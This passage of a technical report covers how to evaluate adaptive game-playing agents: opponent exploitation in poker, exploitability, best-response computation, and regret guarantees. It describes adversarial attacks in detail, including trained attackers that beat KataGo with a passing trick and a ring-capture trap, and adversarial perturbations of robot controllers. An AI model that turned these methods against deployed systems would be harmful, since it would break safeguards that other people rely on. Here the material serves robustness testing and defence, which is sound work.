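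| Over-caller, strong | 0.53 | 0.013 | ±0.102 | 2% |
| Tight passive, strong | 0.53 | 0.046 | ±0.038 | 9% |
| Loose aggressive, strong | 0.60 | 0.193 | ±0.030 | 32% |
| Maniac, strong | 1.26 | 0.821 | ±0.074 | 65% |

The strong maniac accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain. The average gain is 0.106 over all twelve opponents, but about 0.041 over the other eleven. The agent captured 23% of the gain available from all twelve, but only 11% of the gain available from those eleven. It did worse than the baseline against four opponents. The median gain of about 0.06 estimates what the agent would gain against a typical opponent from this set better than the average does.

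Caen and colleagues ran three trials of 3,000 hands against each opponent and calculated each confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That multiplier suits large samples. For three trials, the usual multiplier from Student's t distribution is 4.30, which makes every interval 2.2 times as wide. The published intervals exclude zero for seven gains and two losses, and the wider ones exclude it for five gains and one loss. Neither set accounts for variation between training runs, so a second agent trained the same way might show different gains and losses.

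When an agent adapts during a match, its results from successive hands are not independent, because each result depends on what the agent learned from earlier hands. The tester should therefore treat each match as one observation when calculating a confidence interval, so three matches provide three observations even if they contain thousands of hands.

Comparison with an equilibrium baseline can't fully explain StratFormer's one clear loss, against the moderate over-caller. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folds. But it also did slightly worse than the baseline against an equilibrium opponent, so some of the loss may come from weaker play in general. StratFormer tracks its opponent with running counts of folds, calls and raises. Hiding those counts, as Murgoci and colleagues hid the history, would help separate the two explanations.

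### When the opponent changes

An agent may meet several opponents in a row, and what it learned about one may help or hurt against the next. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with MemoPilot, a language model that writes notes after each game for a second language model that plays. The player never changes, so it can carry what it learns from one game to the next only through the notes.

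The researchers used rock-paper-scissors and limit Texas hold'em. A game of rock-paper-scissors lasted six rounds, and its score was rounds won minus rounds lost. In hold'em, the players played each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so that neither benefited from better cards. For both, the researchers measured the average score over five games against an opponent B, and varied what came before those five games.

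| Before the five scored games | Rock-paper-scissors | Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No notes at any point | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Cold start: no earlier games | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against another opponent, A | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against B | 5.22 | 3.58 |

In rock-paper-scissors, earlier games against B raised the score by 1.94 over a cold start, while earlier games against A lowered it by 0.72. The notes evidently held information about a particular opponent, and the player was slow to discard it. In hold'em, earlier games against A raised the score by 1.23, about four fifths of the 1.55 gained from earlier games against B. Much of what the agent learned in hold'em was apparently useful against either opponent, so it looks more like general improvement at poker than adaptation to B.

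The cold start is not quite a fair comparison, because the agent had no notes in the first of its five games. If that game went like an average game without notes, the other four hold'em games averaged about 2.88, and the advantage from having played A shrinks from 1.23 to about 0.38. In rock-paper-scissors, the same correction raises the disadvantage from having played A from 0.72 to about 1.43. Comparing only the games in which the agent had notes would avoid the problem. Cai and colleagues averaged over 64 runs but give no intervals for these scores, so the remaining hold'em advantage may be noise.

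The agent also scored worse when its opponent changed often. In hold'em, the average score fell from 2.03 to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games. An agent whose notes build up evidence slowly is less likely to overreact to one unusual game, but its notes go out of date when the opponent changes.

Their experiment also shows that M can't be reliably estimated by telling the player the opponent's strategy and measuring its score. When the researchers gave the player a written description of the opponent's true strategy, it scored only 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors, far below the 3.28 it scored with MemoPilot's notes. Knowing the strategy was not enough for the player to work out how to beat it, so using its score of 0.75 as the upper limit would have set that limit much too low.

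To measure how quickly an agent recovers from a change, the tester has to define recovery in advance. *SafeAdapt-Poker* counts the hands from the change until the agent's recent average has stayed above that of a frozen reference policy for a set number of hands in a row. By this measure, its agent took 8.9 hands to recover on average. An agent that played a best response to its current model of the opponent took 44.6, although it gained more against weak opponents, at 0.110 a hand compared with 0.072. This definition is lenient, since an agent can meet it while earning much less than it did before the change.

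Some matches end before the agent recovers, and *SafeAdapt-Poker* keeps these in the analysis by recording the recovery time as longer than the match. Leaving them out would make the average recovery time too short. Suppose an agent recovers after 10 hands in six matches out of ten and never recovers in the other four. Averaging only the six successful matches gives 10 hands, the same as for an agent that recovers in 10 hands every time. Reporting the proportion of matches with a recovery alongside the typical recovery time shows the difference between the two agents.

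### Checking the measure with an agent known to adapt

A result near zero may mean that the agent did not adapt, or that the measure could not detect the adaptation. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had this problem when they tested three language models on five small games. They compared each model's average reward in the first 1,000 hands with its average in the next 1,000. None of the 30 combinations of model, game and memory setting showed a clear sign of adaptation.

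They then ran the same test on a simple agent that they knew to be adaptive. It counted its opponent's public actions and calculated a new best response every 50 hands. In 18 of the 20 pairings of game and opponent, its measured change was also within 0.04 of zero.

Against an opponent that always bets, the agent adapted too early for the measure to show it. In Kuhn poker, its reward rose from 0.14 a hand in the first 100 hands to 0.34 in the rest. If it earned 0.34 a hand from hand 101 onwards, its average over the first 1,000 hands was already 0.32, so the measure would show a real improvement of 0.20 as only 0.02. Rewards also rose early in Liar's Dice, from 0.64 to 0.84, and in Goofspiel, from 2.12 to 2.50.

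In other pairings, the agent had little to exploit. Some opponents played close to equilibrium, and the agent's model of them left out their hidden cards. In Leduc poker, its reward against an equilibrium opponent fell from −0.09 to −0.26 because it was responding to a faulty model. Adapting does not always benefit the agent, so the control needs at least one opponent that the adaptive agent is known to exploit.

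The test therefore could not show whether the language models had adapted. Kingston and colleagues recommend a finer curve that can show changes within the first hundred hands.

Another equally useful check is whether an agent that never adapts scores zero. The adaptability score in *Poker Arena* (2026), an evaluation of language models at poker, appears to fail this check. Half of the score depends on the trend in the gap between an agent's expected value and the chips it won. The other half depends on how much its style of play changes within and between sessions. Under the published formula, the trend component is highest whenever the gap stays level or shrinks. An agent that never changes its play and whose gap stays level would therefore score 0.5, which *Poker Arena* describes as typical. Changing style between sessions also raises the score, even if the change loses money.

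An agent that never adapts can still score well on average. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied games in which players can gain by cooperating as well as by competing. They give an agent one score with uncooperative partners and another with cooperative ones. Each score has the same form as the share of available gain, but uses a worst-case or guaranteed payoff as its baseline. They define the agent's adaptability as the lower of the two scores.

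In one of Pedersen and Crandall's games, three hunters can each earn 20 points by catching a stag together, or a hunter can earn 10 by catching a hare alone. Of the 90 agents trained with a common exploration method, 41 always chased the hare and 49 always chased the stag, so each did well with one kind of partner and badly with the other. The averages across agents made them look more adaptable than they were: between 0.38 and 0.47 with uncooperative partners, depending on the information the agents received, and between 0.58 and 0.66 with cooperative ones. Pedersen and Crandall instead took each agent's lower score before averaging, which gave adaptability scores between 0.07 and 0.13. Taking the lower of the two averages would have given 0.38 to 0.47.

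However, an agent can score high on this measure without learning anything during the match. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move loses a little in the first round against a partner that always defects, and nothing after that. If the game's worst payoff is the baseline for the uncooperative condition, this rule has an adaptability of about 0.97. To find out whether an agent improves with experience of an opponent, the tester still has to record its score over time.

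## Measuring how badly a frozen policy can be beaten

To measure safety, the tester freezes the agent's policy and looks for the opponent that wins the most from it. If the agent keeps a record of its opponent, the tester freezes that record too, because attacking an agent that is still adapting is a separate problem. The opponent can keep learning for as long as the tester's resources allow.

Once the policy is frozen, the agent is part of the exploiter's environment, like the shuffle of the cards. The exploiter then faces a single-player problem, and the optimal solution is called the best response. A computer can calculate the best response exactly in a small game, but the tester has to approximate it in a large one.

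### Exact best responses

The exact calculation covers every way the game could go:

1. For each decision the exploiter might face, list the situations it cannot tell apart, such as the different cards the agent might hold. Game theorists call such a group an information set.
2. Weight each situation by how likely the deal and the agent's policy are to lead there.
3. Starting with the last decisions in the game, choose the action with the highest weighted average payoff.
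4. Carry these values back to earlier decisions, averaging over the agent's moves and over chance, until reaching the start.

Kuhn poker shows why the weights matter. Each player puts in one chip, receives a jack, queen or king, and can then bet one more chip. Suppose the exploiter holds the queen and the agent bets. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If the agent bets only with a king, the exploiter should fold. If it bets with every king and every jack, calling breaks even on average, so the exploiter should call. Folding and calling are equally good when the agent bets with every king and a third of its jacks. It then holds the king in three quarters of its bets, so calling also loses 1 chip on average.

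The tester can average exploitability over the two seats without knowing the game value, because the seats' values cancel in a zero-sum game.

Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response in Leduc poker takes 30 millionths of a second. The time rises steeply with the size of the game. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) report in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* that the same calculation took 76 processor-days for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ game states. They call it hopeless for the no-limit version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which has about 10⁷⁶ game states.

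Even a developer interested in large games can use small ones as a stress test. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and improve game-playing programs. They selected the programs by their results in play, never by exploitability, then calculated exploitability in three small games. In Leduc poker, exploitability was 0.91 for a program with the improved search and position-judging parts, and rose to 1.21 when they added a part that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from its actions. In Liar's Dice, the same addition raised exploitability from 0.47 to 0.57. The researchers attribute these increases to the opponent's ability to mislead the guesses with deceptive actions.

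### Local best response

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling designed local best response for poker games that are too large for the exact calculation. It keeps a probability for every hand the agent might hold and uses the agent's policy to update these probabilities after each of the agent's actions. When it has to act, it looks only a short way ahead, estimates the value of each option by assuming that the agent will just call from then on, and takes the option with the highest value.

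The method needs no training, and Timbers and colleagues note that it has beaten a surprising number of winners of the poker competition. But its results depend on which bets the tester lets it consider. It sometimes wins more when it can only fold or call than when it can also bet the size of the pot or all its chips. A true best response could never do worse with more options, since it could ignore the extra ones, so the method's rule of thumb must be overvaluing some of the larger bets.

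### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with a neural network that learns to exploit the particular agent. Their method, approximate best response, chooses each move as follows:

1. Calculate the probability of each hidden situation from the agent's policy and its actions so far, and draw one at random.
2. Simulate the game from there. Draw the agent's moves from its real policy, and choose the exploiter's moves by a rule that favours options that have done well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends.
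3. If the simulation reaches a position it has not explored, use the network's estimate of the result. If it reaches the end of the game, use the real result. Credit the result to every move along the way.
4. Repeat these steps many times (800 in their card and dice games), then choose a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

After each game, the network trains to predict the search's choices and the final result, which makes the next search stronger. The exploiter never sees the agent's actual cards, but it needs to query the agent's policy. The hidden situations must also be few enough to list.

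In small games, the researchers could compare the learned exploiters with exact best responses. Across six tests in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the exploiters won between 86% and 99.6% of what an exact best response would win. The lowest figure was in Leduc poker, where a neural network won 4.07 of a possible 4.74 against an agent that moves at random.

Errors of this size can distort a comparison between agents. The same kind of exploiter won 4.46 of a possible 4.78 from the A2C agent. These results make the A2C agent look 0.39 worse than the random agent, but the true difference is 0.04.

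Timbers and colleagues also tested both approximate methods in two-player Texas hold'em, against agents simple enough that their exact weakness is known. The table gives winnings in big blinds per game, summed over both seats.

| Frozen agent | Exact best response | Local best response | Learned exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (99.7%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 (99%) | 1.61 (69%) |
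| Moves at random | 8.80 | 5.69 (65%) | 8.71 (99%) |

Local best response does well against the agent that always calls because its rule of thumb describes that agent exactly. It does badly against the random agent because beating that agent takes several steps of planning. The learned exploiter has the opposite pattern. Running only one method would have missed about a third of one agent's weakness, but taking the better of the two results recovers at least 99% of each agent's weakness.

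Taking the better result is valid because no opponent can win more on average than a best response. Any exploiter's true average winnings, minus its game value, are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. The highest of these bounds is the most informative.

Failing to find an opponent that beats a frozen policy does not put an upper bound on how badly it can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent in the style of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Their exploiter learned to beat an early version of the agent, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Yet the finished agent still lost to the higher levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The researchers think their exploiter never won a game by chance, so it had no wins to learn from.

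An exact calculation is better when one is possible. In Leduc poker, the learned method took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact one.

### Why an equilibrium opponent does not test safety

Playing the agent against a Nash equilibrium strategy cannot replace searching for the opponent that beats it by the most, because even the least safe agent can break even in this test. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy, which is also the safest, is to play each move with equal probability. Every policy averages 0 against it, including always playing Paper, which loses every round to Scissors.

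Poker has the same problem. Suppose a Kuhn poker agent acts first, bets with every jack and king, and checks with every queen, then calls two thirds of the time if the opponent bets. This agent bluffs too often with a jack, but it still earns exactly the game value for its seat against an equilibrium opponent, because that opponent calls with a queen just often enough that bluffing with a jack earns the same as checking. An exploiter that always calls with a queen wins more, and the agent's exploitability is 2/9 of a chip per hand.

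An equilibrium opponent does punish some mistakes. In Leduc poker, the A2C agent's loss to such an opponent was about 30% of what a best response would have won. The share was over 80% in Liar's Dice and is zero in the Kuhn and rock-paper-scissors examples, so no standard factor converts a loss against equilibrium play into exploitability.

Two of the 2026 poker papers described earlier make this inference. Caen and colleagues report that StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds a hand worse against an equilibrium opponent than the equilibrium strategy did, and they call this "near-equilibrium safety". They give exact exploitability for all twelve weak opponents, but not for StratFormer. Murgoci and colleagues found that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against equilibrium play in Leduc poker, and concluded that it plays robustly.

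An equilibrium player is one possible exploiter, so StratFormer's loss provides a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, its exploitability against that opponent is at least 0.05 and may be many times higher. A result near zero also shows that the agent makes few mistakes that lose money against sound play and does not throw away chips when it has nothing to exploit. These facts are useful for judging an agent's strength, but they don't limit how much another opponent could win.

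A match against an equilibrium opponent tests only how an adaptive agent plays after observing that opponent. The policy the agent uses after hundreds of hands against a reckless bluffer could be much more exploitable. In Leduc poker, a tester could check this directly by holding the agent's record of such a match fixed, recording its action probabilities at each of the game's 936 information sets, and calculating the exact best response.

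### How search effort changes the verdict

A series of attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, shows how much the measured weakness of a policy can depend on the effort put into finding an opponent that beats it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits, which are roughly the number of continuations simulated per move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

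Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers through repeated games against a frozen KataGo. When an attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To keep attackers from losing every game, they started each one against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

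The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

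Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched version, using 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits a move. Even with ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker is not a good Go player in general, since human amateurs can beat it.

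In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions containing the ring trap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had this training, as well as two defences of their own. One defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving against each other. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was causing the weakness.

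| Defended version | Win rate of an older attacker | Win rate of an attacker trained further against this version |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | 0% of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

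Testing only with the older attackers would have made every version look safe or nearly safe. A developer who trains an agent against a known exploit therefore has to retrain the exploiter before drawing any conclusion. KataGo's own defence also kept failing as training continued. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The developers added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

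The retrained attackers mostly used new forms of the ring trap, but one exploited a different weakness. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a way that revived one of the attacker's dead groups. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much computing as KataGo's.

The amount of search the agent uses also affects how often it can be beaten. After the nine rounds of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended version. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it searched with 4,096. A safety result therefore applies only to the amount of search used in the test, and the tester should choose the amount the agent will use in practice.

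In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer than the rest. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of them, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A tester who had trained one attacker per version would have ranked the versions by how well each attacker's training happened to go.

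### Trying many attackers

The settings used to train an exploiter can matter as much as how long it trains. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) studied this with simulated robots. Its attackers slightly distort what the robot's controller observes and learn which distortions reduce its score the most. Although these attackers are not rival players, the problem of finding the strongest one is the same.

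Researchers trained agents with six different defences and attacked each one with the same 432 configurations of a single attack method. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of configurations (about 22). The lists had little overlap, so settings tuned against one agent often work poorly against another. A tester who reuses them could conclude that an agent is robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

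The choice of attack method also made a large difference. One agent, trained with a defence called PA-ATLA to make a two-legged robot walk, scored 5,781 when nobody attacked it. The strongest attacker of one type reduced its score only to 4,701, but the strongest of another type reduced it to 1,624, so a test with a single attacker could miss most of the agent's weakness. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, froze each finished robot controller, trained a new adversary to push against the robot's body, and reported the result separately from average performance under changed physical conditions. However, they trained only one adversary per controller, which can leave a large weakness undiscovered.

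In their main comparison, Andam and colleagues used three attack methods and 2,328 trained attackers per agent. Attacking the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each robot task. They also checked, for one attack method, whether a smaller random sample of settings would have been enough. The best attack from samples of up to 56 settings was never stronger than the best from the full set of 432, although larger samples came closer.

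A tester with hundreds of results per agent has to choose how to summarise them. Andam and colleagues show five agents' scores against 432 attackers, where the mean and the median both favour an agent that fails catastrophically against a few attackers over one that never does. They recommend reporting the lowest score and the average score against the worst few percent of attackers, called the conditional value at risk. The worst 5% of 432 attackers is about 22.

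The choice of percentage can decide which agent wins. On the walking task, the researchers' own defence, Advis, did better than a rival when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but the rival did better at larger percentages. The tester should therefore choose the percentage before seeing the results. The average also depends on which attackers are on the list. Adding 432 weak attackers would double the number in the worst 5%, so the average would include milder attacks and the agent would appear safer, even though its lowest score would stay the same. Averages over the worst cases are therefore only comparable between agents that faced the same list.

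### If the worst case is hard to find

Some researchers object that exploitability exaggerates the danger, because real opponents may never find the best response. Davis and colleagues compare two strategies with the same exploitability. One loses the maximum amount whenever its opponent makes a particular opening move, and the other loses that amount only to one complete strategy out of a huge number. An opponent would probably discover the first weakness quickly but might never discover the second. Davis and colleagues add that if a strategy stays private, an opponent has to learn about it during play, which makes maximum exploitation even less likely.

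Results from poker support the objection. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pool of Leduc strategies all played each other. The correlation between exploitability and ranking was only 0.15 when the ranking was based on average winnings, and 0.30 when it was made by repeatedly eliminating the worst performer. In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the program that won the limit hold'em event under the elimination method was more exploitable than three of the programs it beat.

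Their answer is to measure an agent against exploiters of several strengths. A response function is a fixed procedure that takes the agent's strategy and produces an opponent. If f is the response function and π the agent's policy, then the agent's score is

v_f(π) = u₁(π, f(π))

where u₁ is the agent's average payoff. A procedure that ignores π gives an ordinary fixed opponent, while one that calculates the exact best response gives the worst case. The useful information comes from the procedures in between.

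Davis and colleagues built these from UCT, a search method that learns by sampling play against the agent. With no samples, UCT produces a random opponent, and as the number of samples grows, the opponent approaches a best response. Plotting the agent's score against the number of samples shows how many samples an exploiter needs to win by a given amount.

They used this to design Leduc strategies that are hard to exploit in practice. One strategy, trained against UCT opponents with 10,000 samples, earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy did against opponents with that many samples or fewer. But it was far more exploitable, and UCT opponents with many more samples could beat it. Which strategy is better depends on how much effort its opponents will make, and comparing exploitability alone would not have shown this.

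The amount of computing needed to train an exploiter gives a similar measure for games that are too large for exact calculations. This measure is especially useful in Go and chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a frozen agent with no randomness that loses to a single clever line of play has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns. They found that their Go exploiter took longer to succeed when its target searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues likewise count an agent as more robust if an attacker needs more computing to defeat it. By that standard, the KataGo defences improved robustness, even though attackers beat all of them.

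Neither measure fully establishes how likely an agent is to be exploited in use. Both measure the effort one particular method required, and a better method could require less. An exploit may also be hard to find but easy to repeat. A Go expert who worked on the first KataGo study learned the ring trap by reading the attacker's games, then won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. The same person beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program, whose makers had no part in the study. Keeping an agent private offers little protection if it shares a weakness with a public one.

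The objection therefore matters most for a private agent that plays short matches against opponents who don't share what they learn, and much less for a program that anyone can download and attack for as long as they like. In both cases, the tester can report the largest loss found, the losses to weaker exploiters, and the compute each exploiter needed.

### Retesting the strongest exploiter

The highest score among many exploiters is partly luck, just like the highest score among many versions of an agent. Reporting the best exploiter's score therefore makes the agent look less safe than it is.

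Reporting the highest average among many exploiters can make a perfectly safe agent look substantially weak. Suppose a tester trains 100 exploiters against a uniform rock-paper-scissors player and plays each for 100 rounds. Every exploiter's true average is zero. The result of a round has a standard deviation of 0.82, so each measured average has a standard error of 0.082. The highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, or roughly 0.2 a round.

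Incomplete search lowers an estimate of exploitability, and taking the maximum over noisy results raises it. That maximum could therefore be above or below the true value, so it is no longer a lower bound.

The tester can remove this bias by using the first games only to choose the strongest exploiter, then playing that exploiter against the agent in fresh games and reporting only the new result. Luck in the first games cannot affect the fresh ones. In the example, 10,000 new rounds would reduce the standard error to about 0.008, and the apparent weakness would almost certainly disappear. If the tester retests several finalists and reports the best, the same bias returns, though it is smaller. One way to correct for it is to use a stricter confidence level, such as 99% for each of five finalists, which gives at least 95% confidence that all five limits hold.

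Wang and colleagues came close to this procedure. They tracked their Go attacker's progress with 50 games per saved version, then reported 1,007 wins in 1,052 games for the strongest version. Over 50 games, the measured win rate of an attacker that truly wins 90% of the time has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the best of many saved versions could easily look several points too strong. The larger sample has a standard error of only 0.6 points, which supports a true win rate of at least 94%. Li and colleagues, who studied game-playing programs written by a language model, similarly ran a separate confirmation tournament before accepting a new champion.

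## Measuring safety while the agent is still learning

An adaptive agent uses a learning rule to produce its policy for the next round from the history of the match, so there is no single policy to freeze and test. An adversary can influence that history, and may be able to lead the agent from a safe policy to one the adversary knows how to beat. A safety test therefore has to cover the whole learning rule, including its behaviour after histories that no ordinary opponent would produce.

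### A decoy in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent finds the opponent's most frequent past move and plays whatever beats it. If Rock ties with another move, the agent treats Rock as the most frequent, so its first move is Paper. This is a simpler relative of fictitious play, which weighs all the counts. An opponent could play the following 302 rounds against it:

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Agent's total at the end |
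|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Rock | Paper | 100 |
| 101–201 | Scissors | Paper | −1 |
| 202–302 | Paper | Rock | −102 |

The agent keeps playing Paper through round 201 because, at that point, the opponent has played Scissors only as often as Rock. It then switches to Rock, which is what the opponent wants. A tester who stopped at round 100 would have recorded perfect adaptation.

Freezing this agent's first policy and testing it would at least reveal a problem, since always playing Paper has exploitability 1. But if the agent instead plays uniformly for the first 100 rounds while it counts, its starting policy has exploitability zero, and an exploiter trained against that policy would find no way to win on average. The same 302 moves still leave this agent 202 points behind on average, because it breaks even over the first 100 rounds and loses all of the remaining 202.

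*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar mistake in tests of programs that work out their strategy during play. Testers would record the program's move in every situation, combine the moves into one fixed strategy, and calculate that strategy's exploitability.

In their counterexample, the first player secretly picks Heads or Tails. A public random event then puts the second player in one of two situations, and the second player wins by picking the opposite side. Picking Heads in one situation and Tails in the other is perfectly safe, because the first player can't predict which situation will come up. The program PlayCache picks Heads in whichever situation it meets first and Tails in the other, then repeats those choices forever. A tester who asks for its choice in each situation gets a perfectly safe strategy, whatever order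 they ask in. But PlayCache always picks Heads in its first game, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that game by picking Heads too.

The researchers also emulated Online Outcome Sampling, a published algorithm that recalculates its strategy before each move. Each strategy it calculated had an exploitability of about 0.001, but it used a different one in each situation, and the combination had an exploitability of 0.17.

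One proposal is to test the learning rule for soundness. A rule is (k, ε)-sound if, in every match of at least k games, its expected average score against any opponent is no more than ε below the game value. To check this exactly, the tester treats the whole match as one long game, with the agent's rule as part of the environment, and calculates the opponent's best response.

That game grows exponentially with the length of the match. Each round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible results, so ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories. The calculation is still feasible if the agent remembers little. The agent in the decoy example uses only the opponent's three move counts, which have about 4.7 million possible combinations over 302 rounds. The calculation can't be simplified this way for an agent whose memory is a large neural network.

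### When snapshots look worse than the rule

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and reject a rule because its individual policies are exploitable. Suppose an agent always plays Paper until its total score falls to −5, then plays uniformly at random for the rest of the match. Every snapshot before the switch has exploitability 1, but no opponent can expect to win more than 5 points from the agent in total, an average of 0.005 a round over 1,000 rounds.

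This agent also adapts well to some opponents. Against the Rock-leaning opponent from earlier, which plays Rock half the time, it wins on average about 242 of the 250 points available over 1,000 rounds. It has about a 3% chance of ever falling to −5.

Snapshot exploitability is still useful because it measures how much the agent could lose in the next round. To bound the loss over a whole match, the tester needs either an exploitability bound that holds for every policy the agent might reach or a direct guarantee on the total loss.

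### Regret and a guarantee for the whole match

Researchers usually state such guarantees in terms of regret. The ordinary version, called external regret, is

regret = [the highest total any one fixed strategy would have scored against the opponent's actual moves] − [the agent's total]

A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does. Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is a standard example. For each move, it adds up what that move would have scored in every round so far. It then gives the move a weight of exp(η × that total) and chooses moves with probability proportional to their weights. The learning rate η controls how quickly it reacts.

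Three steps give a bound on its regret over T rounds of rock-paper-scissors:

1. The weights sum to 3 at the start. If the best single move would have scored G in total, the final sum is at least exp(ηG), because that move's weight alone is that large.
2. In a round where the agent's expected score is s, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(ηs + η²/2). This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, because scores lie between −1 and 1.
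3. If S is the agent's total expected score, multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives exp(ηG) ≤ 3 × exp(ηS + η²T/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives G − S ≤ ln(3)/η + ηT/2.

The bound is smallest when η = √(2 ln(3)/T). For 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.047 and the regret is at most 46.9 points.

This gives a safety guarantee because in every round one of the three moves would have won, one would have drawn and one would have lost. The three moves' totals therefore sum to zero, and the best total can't be negative. So Hedge loses at most 46.9 points in expectation, or about 0.047 a round, against any adversary, even one that knows Hedge's rule and sees every past move. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proves the same limit for zero-sum games by comparing Hedge with a version that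 updates continuously.

The regret bound also guarantees some adaptation. Always playing Paper would earn 250 points on average from the Rock-leaning opponent over 1,000 rounds, so Hedge earns at least 203.

An opponent can win part of the permitted loss by repeating the cycle Rock, Scissors, Paper. Hedge is then slightly more likely to play the move that loses next, and the opponent wins about η/3 a round, or 16 points over 1,000 rounds. Assos and colleagues show more generally that, in many zero-sum games, an opponent who knows the learning rate can win an amount proportional to ηT beyond the game value.

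A bound like this limits the expected total, so luck can still move the result of a single 1,000-round match by about 30 points either way. The bound also requires the agent to use fresh randomness every round. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) studies agents that respond to a random sample of past rounds. Regret stays low against adaptive opponents if the agent draws a new sample every round, but it can grow in proportion to the length of the match if the agent keeps adding to one running sample. A test against fixed opponents might not reveal this difference.

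The bound also counts from the first round, so it can hold even when an opponent wins back points the agent earned earlier. If an opponent plays Rock for 500 rounds, Hedge earns about 475 points. If the opponent then switches to Scissors, Hedge loses about 235 of them over the next 250 rounds. Its total is still positive, so the guarantee holds, but someone who started using the agent at round 501 would lose heavily.

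A learning rule can limit the total expected loss to a constant, however long the match. In *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and gives a small weight to a no-regret learner. Whenever the equilibrium strategy appears to be doing much worse than the best alternative, the agent restarts the learner with double the weight. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's expected loss never exceeds 2 points with this report's scoring, but if the match is long enough, it still wins an amount proportional to the match's length against a fixed opponent with a weakness.

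With the proof's settings, a 1,000-round match starts with a weight of only 1/141 on the learner. The Rock-leaning opponent would have to play for about 2,250 rounds before the first doubling. In 1,000 rounds, the agent would therefore win at most about 2 of the 250 available points, far fewer than a tester might expect from the guarantee alone.

### What regret leaves out

Ordinary regret compares the agent with a fixed strategy while holding the opponent's moves constant, but an opponent that reacts would have moved differently against that strategy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the agent's original moves while the agent plays others. An agent could also achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally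 bad.

Policy regret compares the agent's total score with what a fixed sequence of moves would have scored if the agent had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. The proof uses an opponent that punishes one particular first move for the rest of the match. A learner that opens with that move loses every later round, but its ordinary regret is still zero because no later choice would have helped.

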